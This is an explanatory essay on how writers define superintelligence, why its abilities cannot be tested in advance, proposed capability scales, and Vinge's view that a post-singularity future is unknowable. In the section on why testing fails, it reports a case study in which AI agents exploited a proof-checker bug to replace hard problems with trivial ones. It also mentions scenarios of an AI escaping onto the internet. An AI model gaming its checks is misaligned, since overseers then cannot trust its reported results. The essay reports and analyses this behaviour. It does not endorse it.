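# Reasoning About the Capabilities of Systems Far More Capable Than Their Designers

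## What superintelligence means and why nobody can test it in advance

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence, usually a machine's, that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all areas of thought. No such system exists as of December 2026. Some writers claim that one could cure ageing, copy human minds into computers, or surround a star with machinery to collect its energy. Others reply that slow experiments and difficult materials would hold it up, as they do human scientists. These writers do not always mean the same thing by "superintelligence".

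### What the word covers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1964) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition later writers still quote. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument depends on the word "all" in the definition. A machine that beat every human at everything except machine design would not meet the definition, and the argument would not apply to it.

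The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual term. His 2014 book of that name, as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (study notes from an online group that read the book), applies it to any mind that far surpasses "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This is looser than Good's version, since "virtually all" allows exceptions and "humans" could mean average people or the best ones. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) was more exact. It required a superintelligence to be far ahead of the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are very bad at much that a single brain does easily. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation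 with the scientific community.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses such collectives as the standard for superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, is not ASI because it excels at only one task. A system that only matched human experts in every domain would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

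Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for ASI. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. Genewein and colleagues compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years over the decade, and the system would have to do better in about one year.

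The definition uses 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology could not do that within ten years. Genewein and colleagues also considered counting a system as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the results. They rejected this test partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people working with an AI might still contribute something long after it had surpassed them.

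The definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a million copies of an AGI, each no cleverer than an ordinary person, work together as one well-run organisation. Genewein and colleagues would call this an ASI if the organisation met their threshold, since they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of running copies. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, the answer depends on whether the copies form one intellect or only a company.

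### Faster, more numerous, or better in kind

By 2014 Bostrom had dropped his objection to groups. His book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the study notes, sets them out with page references.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, that runs 10,000 times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because four hours at that speed are equivalent to 40,000 hours of human thought, or about twenty years of full-time work.

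A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. As an example, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If one person in every ten billion has the genius of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

That sum assumes that geniuses add up, and one commenter on the study notes doubted it, since Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people. By the commenter's own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members write. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought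 the problems themselves had become harder. Many laboratories could have made the first measurements on graphene, but some years later a publishable experiment meant stacking flawless sheets of two materials, wiring them at exact points and then destroying the surface underneath. Both explanations fit the decline, and the count was unpublished, so the exchange does not settle how clever MegaEarth would be, though head count alone is a poor guide to it.

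A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. In Bostrom's illustration, it would surpass people at least as far as people surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Neither speed nor numbers seem to explain the gap between people and other animals, since elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Bostrom infers that specific features of the human brain account for much of the gap. If so, other such features may exist that no human has, and a mind that had them could solve problems that no number of ordinary people could.

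The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew much the same line between speed and quality two decades earlier, in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He calls a human-like mind that runs much faster "weak superhumanity". He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He calls a mind that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". Vinge doubts that a dog's mind would produce any human insight, even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years.

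Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak version. This is understandable, because we can predict what a fast mind could do by taking a human project and dividing the thinking time. We can't do a similar calculation for a mind of higher quality. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, ten people in parallel find it only a bit sooner, and it is not obvious what "ten times the quality" would mean. Bostrom argues that any one form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so the differences between them may matter less in the long run. But predictions that are safe for a fast human may be worthless for a different kind of mind.

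### Why ordinary testing fails

Engineers usually find out what a machine can do by building one and trying it. They cannot do this with superintelligence because none exists. Some forms of it are further from our experience than others. Firms, governments and research fields provide plenty of evidence about collective intelligence, but nobody has observed a human-level mind running at a thousand times normal speed. Animals provide a comparison with intelligence below the human range, but, as Bostrom acknowledges in his book, nobody has experience of any intelligence above it.

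Suppose a laboratory did build one. Its designers could not perform the hardest tasks themselves, so they would have no answers of their own to compare with the machine's. That does not always prevent testing. Nobody has to lift ten tonnes to test a crane, and programmers who would lose to their own chess engine can still rank it by playing it against other engines, because the rules of chess settle who won. No such rules exist for a treatment meant to slow ageing over decades or a plan to reform an economy, and the designers would wait years to see whether the machine's answer had worked.

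The remaining option is to test the system, but people less capable than the system would have to write the test. Once a system answers every question correctly, its score no longer shows whether it is slightly or vastly better than the people who wrote them. AI systems are already mastering new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) faster and faster. According to Genewein and colleagues, designing a finite, practical benchmark of general ability above the human level is an unsolved problem.

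Tests can also have flaws that let a system cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the work became difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the assigned problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. An examiner who looked only at the scores would have thought the mathematics was excellent. These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and a more capable system would presumably find more such flaws, including some that its examiners could not recognise afterwards.

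Even the DeepMind definition does not provide a usable test. To apply it literally, an examiner would have to recruit tens of thousands of experts, restrict them to the technology of 2010 and wait ten years for their answer. Genewein and colleagues concede that this benchmark would be completely impractical. They add that people given an ASI would not recognise it as one if they used it only for mundane tasks.

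They suggest having AI write the tests, having systems compete against one another, or setting an open-ended goal such as general scientific progress and observing the results. A contest shows which system is better at that contest but little about what either could do elsewhere, and open-ended goals give slow and sparse feedback. All three methods also require a system that already exists, so anyone who wants to know beforehand what a superintelligence could do has to rely on argument or on evidence about something else.

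### What, how and how soon

Arguments about superintelligence often conflate what a system could achieve with how and how soon it would do so. Good was confident that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. He declined to speculate about how, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In a passage that Vinge quotes, he also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, a prediction that proved wrong.

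Nobody built such a machine by the date Good predicted. His timing was wrong, but that doesn't affect his first claim. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has a few years left. If it also fails, that would be little evidence about what such an intelligence could do once it existed.

People also make the opposite mistake and assume that what is possible is imminent. Bostrom warned in 1998 that a study of physical feasibility shows at best what will happen if people want it to, and gives no date. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats what AI could do separately from how soon it could do it. The paper concludes that the limits of prediction do not put much of a ceiling on what AI could do, and that no significant minimum is known for the time AI would need to become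 superhuman. The second conclusion means only that we have no proof the process must be slow, which is much weaker than evidence that it will be fast.

Existing systems are the nearest thing we have to evidence, and as of December 2026 their abilities are very uneven. In some areas AI has surpassed specialists. It has solved mathematical problems that experts had left open, and it has found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A programmer used AI to translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into a different programming language in under two weeks. Yet Genewein and colleagues report that today's models have trouble learning continuously after training, handling very long tasks and planning reliably. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count as AGI.

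Writers hold five main views on how far anyone can reason from systems like these to a superintelligence. Vinge and others hold that nobody can know anything specific about a future shaped by superhuman minds. A second group thinks people can predict the result a more capable agent will reach even when they cannot predict its methods. A third estimates a minimum level of capability by starting from abilities that people or existing machines already have and asking what more speed, more copies or better tools would add. A fourth uses physics and mathematics, including the theory of an ideal learner called AIXI, to establish limits that no system could exceed. A fifth holds that experiments, materials and institutions would limit a superintelligence long before the laws of physics did.

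## The levels of superintelligence that writers describe

People who disagree about what a superintelligence could do often have very different machines in mind. One imagines a program that does the work of a good research department, another a computer as wide as the Solar System. Several writers have proposed scales to clear up the confusion. Some rank what a system can do, while others rank its computing power or how far a process of growth has gone. A system can move up one scale without moving up another.

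### Stages of growth

One of the older scales has only two stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer later known for warning about the dangers of AI, set them out in 1998 in a comment on Vinge's essay. The first stage, "Horizon", begins when somebody or something with more than human ability, even in a single field, starts to complicate history. Technology then produces cleverer minds, which produce better technology, and this slow loop could last a generation. The second stage, "Transcend", begins once somebody writes a "seed" AI that can improve its own program. The loop then runs in software, and Yudkowsky wrote that it could finish in a fraction of a second, starting from a seed far less capable than a human.

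Yudkowsky offered these as informed guesses and gave no calculation for the fraction of a second. The stages differ in what drives the growth, and he did not describe what a mind could do at the end of either. The start of Horizon is hard to date because he did not specify how much a system has to complicate history. On a loose reading, the stage has already begun, since AI has surpassed specialists in parts of mathematics.

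The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more specific. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and it defines five milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which can replace the whole coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI. To qualify, a system placed in such a company today and using 5% of its computing power would have to be as productive alone as the company's human coders would be without any AI.

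A Superhuman AI Researcher also has what the project calls research taste, or skill at choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. It is as good at this as a staff whose members all match the company's best researcher, so the human researchers become obsolete. A Superintelligent AI Researcher's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.

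The last two milestones concern general ability. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. ASI, the final milestone, is better than the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

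The project measures "twice the distance" in standard deviations, a statistical measure of spread. Suppose a company has about 700 researchers whose skill follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. The best of them will be roughly three standard deviations above the median, which puts the Superintelligent AI Researcher six above that, at nine. On that curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that good, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the project imagines drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths. The arithmetic is exact, but nobody could use it to check a real system, and nobody knows what a researcher at nine standard deviations could discover.

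Genewein and colleagues require ASI to outperform large groups of experts, not only individuals. A system far better than every individual would count as ASI for the AI Futures Project but could still do worse than a large organisation. The project also warns that its model estimates general ability only very roughly from skill at AI research. A company might pass the first three milestones with a system that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at running a hospital.

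### From a company to a galaxy

Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation, thinks that arguments about AI safety contain a hidden assumption about how big the superintelligence is. *Sizes of superintelligence*, Turchin's short classification, lists seven possibilities:

1. a system above the human level
2. a system the size of Google
3. a system that does in one year what humanity does in a hundred
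4. a system that matches the whole of biological evolution in one year
5. a "Jupiter brain", or planet-sized computer, with a billion simulations of the past
6. a brain the size of a galaxy
7. a system with an IQ of 3^3^3, which is about 7.6 trillion

Turchin places the first threats to humanity's existence between the Google-sized system and the one that does a century's work in a year. Nanobots, which are machines on the scale of molecules, come later. An AI that had just escaped onto the internet would be smaller than Google and short of computing power, so it would have trouble designing a nanobot from first principles. This is a useful objection to stories in which a program escapes and soon has nanobots.

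The list doesn't rank systems by a single measure, though. The century and evolution levels describe how much a system achieves in a year. The Jupiter brain and the galactic brain are hardware, and a planet-sized computer running bad software could achieve less than a human. The top level is an IQ score in the trillions, which has no meaning because IQ only ranks people against other people. When a reader asked what matching evolution involved, Turchin first agreed that it was something like simulating evolution in detail, then offered to reduce it to creating something as complex as the human body, which would take a very different amount of work.

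Turchin's list shows how wide a range of capabilities the word "superintelligence" covers. The ASI that Genewein and colleagues define is already demanding, but it would fall somewhere between the list's levels for Google and for a century of humanity's work, so most of the list lies above it.

A "century of progress" is also an imprecise measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI would probably bring a hundred years of technological development in less than ten. That could be as little as a tenth of the speed on Turchin's list. At a tenfold acceleration from 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come late that year and the Moon landing in mid-1929. But according to the paper, mathematics and computer science would speed up much more than drug development, which depends on slow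 experiments. In one year, a system could therefore do a century of mathematics but only a few years of medicine.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI helps to make more powerful AI. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots manufacture more chips. For each loop, Forethought estimates how many factors of ten effective compute (the amount of computation available, adjusted for how efficiently programs use it) could grow by before reaching physical limits.

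Forethought bases its software estimate on the human brain. It puts a lifetime of human learning at about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it guessed that training GPT-6, an OpenAI model that did not exist at the time, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model is worth as much as one in the brain, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation, so software can still improve by at least five factors of ten. Software could probably become more efficient than the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought allows four to ten more factors of ten for this, which gives a range of nine to fifteen, and takes the midpoint of twelve.

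The estimate for chip technology is a 200-fold improvement with current kinds of chip, and about a millionfold if engineers approach the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. Chip production depends on electricity, and AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's supply in early 2025. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply total energy capture by 3,000, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's output from space would multiply this by about another billion.

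Together, these figures allow 12 factors of ten from software alone and 18 from software and chip technology. With more chip production, the total is 23 using energy collected on Earth, or 32 using the Sun's whole energy output. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and sets aside human constraints such as regulation. The chip and energy figures start from things engineers can measure, but the software figure rests on a comparison with the brain. Its range of 9 to 15 factors of ten means the top estimate is a million times the bottom one.

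According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, OpenAI's GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant almost nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. If the totals are right, the twelve factors of ten would equal about two more increases in compute of that size, though each might not improve the system's abilities by as much.

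This does not follow, because how much extra computation helps depends on the task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a computer the size of a star could do no better than draw against that child. Performance on other tasks might keep improving with extra computation for a very long time, but we can't tell from Forethought's totals which tasks those are.

The AI Futures Project tries to connect computation with ability. In the mid-2026 version of its model, it assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. This is better than counting operations, since the points come from tasks that systems have performed. But somebody still has to work out what a system with a hundred more points could do, without any such system to test.

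Fiction ties ability to hardware more firmly than any of these. Orion's Arm's *Singularity Levels*, an encyclopedia entry for a shared science-fiction universe, ranks minds from SI:1, which think thousands of times faster than people, to SI:6, which run on thousands of planet-sized and star-sized computers. Each level is incomprehensible to the ones below. *M-Brain, Moon Brain* (Getchell, 2005) puts the minimum for a full SI:3 mind at a computer of around 10²¹ kilograms, roughly a seventieth of the mass of our Moon. In the story, lesser minds can observe how large a higher mind is and some of what it does, but they cannot verify its level. None of this is evidence about real machines, but the writers did identify a real difficulty, which is that measuring a machine's size doesn't show how intelligent it is.

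### A system rewrites its own program

Three changes recur across these scales, usually in the same order. In the first, a system improves its own software and so gets more ability out of the computers it already has, as in Yudkowsky's Transcend and Forethought's software loop. This step comes first because it needs no new factories, though it does need a system that is already good at programming and at judging which changes are worth trying, and enough computing power to test them.

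In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) distinguishes between improvements an AI system could make to its hardware, learning, code and goals. Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level, but small improvements at several levels could still combine into a mild form of superintelligence, without a cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

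Writers also differ on who does the rewriting. Yudkowsky imagined one program editing itself. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, argues that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and development, and that AI agents which transform themselves have no natural role in it. The AI Futures Project's milestones fit this second picture, since an Automated Coder replaces a company's staff and need not edit its own code. The difference affects what would count as evidence, because someone waiting for a program to edit itself overnight could miss a laboratory where AI does more of the research every month.

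People have observed the beginnings of the laboratory version. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. The evidence behind that number is messy. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average speed-up of four times in an April 2026 survey, but they may well overestimate how much their own product helps them.

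Kokotajlo guesses that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about twenty times, so even the enthusiastic survey estimate is well below the first milestone. Coding is also only part of AI research, and a laboratory whose programmers work twice as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Some experimental programs edit their own code, but people set them up and choose the tests that determine which edits are kept.

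### It rebuilds its hardware

Improvements in software eventually reach the limits of the existing machines. The second change is for the system to design and build better machines, starting with chips. This depends on the first change, because the system would have to do research now done by engineers at Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment. Although designing a chip is mostly thinking, making a billion of them takes mines, factories and power stations.

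*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could enlarge the physical economy, expects this growth to begin with people. AI could direct human workers, which might make ordinary manual workers nearly as productive as the very best are today, or more so. This stage would probably come before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires only better thinking by the AI. The gains would run out fairly soon because human efficiency has a limit, and further demand would then push companies to develop robots. Nanotechnology is a later stage.

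Engineers already use AI for pieces of this work. Google, for example, has used a program called AlphaChip to arrange the components on several generations of its own AI chips. That is one task in a long process, and people and conventional factories still do most of the rest. Nobody has observed an AI system design a chip, have machines manufacture it without human help, and then run on it.

The more ambitious version of the second change is molecular manufacturing, which means building objects by using very small machines to place molecules precisely. Supporters expect it to be fast, because machines that can copy themselves could expand production without the years-long wait for a new factory. They also expect it to make computers denser. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reports an estimate that a molecular computer could store one bit in about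 ten atoms.

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence and molecular manufacturing would each lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build the molecular machines, and anybody who had the machines could easily build hardware more powerful than a brain. Without them, Bostrom thought, important parts of the world might still change very quickly, but nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Turchin, however, thinks a system could develop nanobots only if it could do at least a century of humanity's work in a year. Much of the difference between their views comes from what each means by a superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires far more capability than Turchin's escaped AI has, since that AI is only somewhat above human level and has few computers.

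No one has built a general-purpose molecular factory, and engineers dispute whether one is possible. Living cells are the nearest thing anyone has observed. They assemble proteins from smaller molecules by following genetic instructions, and they copy themselves, but they cannot build whatever a designer asks for.

### It spreads over planets and stars

In the third change, the system keeps adding hardware until its computers are as big as planets or surround a star. Writers expect the gain to be in quantity, with more memory, more simulations, and more minds running at once. This change depends heavily on the second, because people could not plausibly assemble computers that large by hand. The builders would need machines that can make more machines and turn the material of planets into computers.

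A Jupiter brain is a computing system on the scale of a planet or larger. Sandberg, who thinks the term probably came from Perry Metzger, describes a trade-off between speed and cooling in its design. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a fast computer should be compact, or its parts will spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. But a compact computer is hard to cool, and spreading it out to shed heat makes the delays longer.

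Gravity also limits the size. Sandberg calculates that a solid diamond sphere would start to collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, which is about one and a half times the Earth's radius and much smaller than Jupiter's. A less dense structure could be larger, since halving the density doubles the possible radius, but signals would take longer to cross it.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, another piece by Sandberg, gives the longest signal delay across a sphere as its diameter divided by the speed of light. For the diamond sphere, that is about 65 milliseconds. Delays inside a human brain can reach 100 milliseconds, but neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so the longest delay lasts only about ten firings. A processor that takes one step every nanosecond would complete 65 million steps before a signal crossed the sphere. Distant parts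 of a Jupiter brain might therefore have to work more independently than the regions of a human brain do.

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), the computer scientist Robert Bradbury called Jupiter brains obsolete. He pointed out that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all the power of a star, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed a set of nested shells instead, which he named the Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls.

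*Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (2014) describes a computer made of nested shells around the Sun. The innermost shell computes with energy from sunlight and gives off waste heat on its outer side. A larger, cooler shell computes with that heat and passes its own waste heat to a third. The builders add shells until the outermost is nearly as cold as interstellar space. Bradbury estimated that a single shell might use about 30% of the star's energy and a full set 80% to 90%, with each shell made from whatever material computes best at its temperature.

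Bradbury estimated that a Matrioshka brain would have 1,000 to 10,000 trillion times the "thought capacity" of the entire human population. The figure describes how much the machine could think, but whether its thinking would be worth the energy depends on its software, and therefore on the first change. Bradbury also accepted that a Jupiter brain might be quicker on a limited set of problems, because its signals travel shorter distances. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), a message from later that year, he agreed with a reader that a larger brain thinks more slowly as a whole and that growth brings diminishing returns. Light takes eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a signal would take more than a quarter of an hour to cross a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit.

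A star-sized computer is the one item on these scales that astronomers could look for elsewhere. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin and Adams for computing layers inside the dust around an old, swollen star. The device would be roughly as large as our Solar System, and a telescope would show it as an object at about −170°C. Its heat would cover a narrower range of wavelengths than that of natural dust clouds, so astronomers should be able to tell them apart. They have not confirmed one so far. If they did, they could work out from its heat how much energy it was using, but not what it was computing.

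## The view that nothing specific can be known

Vinge's 1993 essay is about what he called the technological singularity, the moment when something more intelligent than a human begins to drive progress. He took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, and explained five years later that it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He meant that people's usual ways of predicting the future would stop working, not that anything would become infinite. In the strongest version of his view, nobody living before the singularity can know anything specific about the world after it.

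### A wall across the future

Vinge thought science-fiction writers had run into this problem before almost anyone else. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and they had once set their most fantastic inventions millions of years in the future. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, Vinge wrote, more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed too far off to predict, since minds greater than ours would probably exist before anyone could build such an empire.

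Novelists have a harder job than forecasters, however. A novel needs characters with motives and something to say to each other, while a forecaster might just need to know whether people will still exist. The novelists' difficulty is therefore only weak evidence that nobody can know anything.

Vinge also explained why he expected prediction to fail. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before they try it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separates humans from other animals. Speed is only part of the difference. In his example, a dog's mind gains no human insight from a thousand years of accelerated thought. Forecasters who picture a superintelligence as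 a very quick person therefore leave out the abilities that people lack and cannot picture.

Vinge nevertheless made some predictions about strongly superhuman minds. He expected them to exchange information much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such beings, because those ideas assume separate minds that stay much the same. These predictions are fairly specific, so even in 1993 Vinge did not hold strictly to the view that nothing specific can be known. But about what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he said he had "only analogies to point to".

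Vinge's critics seized on an analogy between people and goldfish. It isn't in the 1993 essay, but Vinge took it up in a 1998 debate with them, writing that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. A goldfish may spend its whole life in a living room without learning what the room is for. If people stood in the same relation to a superintelligence, they could watch it work every day and still lack the ideas to describe what it was doing. Vinge made the strongest form of the claim in *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, where he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point".

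### Why nobody can predict every move

Comparisons with animals suggest that such a gap could exist, but they do not show that people are on the wrong side of one. A tighter argument comes from chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can predict, without a computer's help, exactly which move Deep Blue will make in any position.
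2. In a game of their own, that person can work out what Deep Blue would do and play that move.
3. Someone who always plays Deep Blue's moves plays at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than this person.
5. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and the person cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Predicting a better player's exact moves therefore requires being as good as that player. Similarly, novelists can't write a character cleverer than themselves, a rule Arbital calls Vinge's Law. Anyone who builds a superhuman chess program can't foresee its exact moves, and an AI that designs a better AI must approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor will do.

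The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the argument from chess to everything a superintelligence might do. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He points out that the developers of Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, but not what it would do on each turn.

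"Precisely and consistently" is a demanding standard. An average chess player can often predict a grandmaster's next move, because when one side captures a queen the other usually has to capture one back. The argument rules out getting every move right, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than random guessing. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when nobody can work out its details without running it step by step.

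The argument also assumes that the predictor works unaided and has limited time. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by carrying out all of its calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. People could run a copy of the program instead, but only after somebody had built the machine, so this wouldn't help anyone who wants to know beforehand what it could do.

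Greater intelligence gives no advantage in a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that the machine might act outside the game, for example by turning some of its circuits into a radio, getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. A system can also surprise people without being cleverer than they are, by searching where people seldom look, so surprise alone is poor evidence of superintelligence.

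Yampolskiy goes too far when he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's next move, but its programmers could be sure that it would never move a rook diagonally. It is hard to say whether anyone could obtain similar guarantees for a superintelligence acting in the open world, and Yampolskiy's proof does not settle the question.

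Failing to predict an idea is also different from being unable to understand it. Chess commentators regularly explain moves that they would never have found. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models may be, distinguishes between ideas that people were unlikely to come up with but can understand once they see them, and ideas that may be unavailable to human minds. The chess argument gives us reason to expect moves and inventions that people would not have found, but not ones that people could never understand, which Vinge's goldfish analogy requires.

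Arbital describes a case in between, in which people would not recognise a good plan even if they saw it. Somebody in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. They would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. A teacher could explain the physics, and they would notice the room getting colder, but an eleventh-century forecaster had no teacher and no air conditioner to look at. This case is the best support for Vinge's view, because it requires only that the forecaster live before the relevant discoveries, without assuming any permanent limit on human understanding.

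### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on an email list for two weeks that September. The critics objected more often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable than to the idea that machines could become as intelligent as people, which was the objection he was used to hearing.

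Bostrom thought that people underestimated how strong a claim they were making when they called the world after the singularity unpredictable. He took the word to mean that nobody could have knowledge of that world, which is a stronger claim than saying that we know little about it now and might learn more through research. If the stronger claim were true, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world afterwards.

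This consequence would be unwelcome, but that doesn't make the claim false. The objection works better against people who hold the claim and still want to influence the outcome, as Vinge did. In 1993 he wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that people might not know which push was right. If he knew nothing about what came after, he would have had no grounds for preferring one push to another.

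Bostrom also made some predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought competing agents would partly follow the logic of economics, and whoever built the first superintelligence would pass on their values to it, which would shape the world. The last prediction assumes that the builders make no serious mistake about the machine's goals. Bostrom could not test any of these predictions.

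The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" meant, and argued that a future is predictable to some extent if we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give Clinton a very high probability. By this standard, Vinge's claim is hard to defend, because a single outcome that we can reasonably call unlikely is enough to refute it.

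Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison, which assumes that no mind can understand one far more capable than itself. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have language and logic, which can express an enormous range of ideas, and they have built sciences of the mind. Hanson thought this was enough to understand the general nature of much more capable minds, even if people first had to learn some new concepts. He may be right that abstraction is the step that matters. But humans are the only species known to have developed it to this degree, and it is hard for them to tell whether there is a further step they have not taken.

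In the email debate, Hal Finney argued that even insects do better than the comparison implies. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it is right to avoid large animals, since some people do try to catch butterflies. People might likewise predict a few things about a superintelligence that matter to them without following its thoughts. Such predictions could still miss some dangers, just as avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

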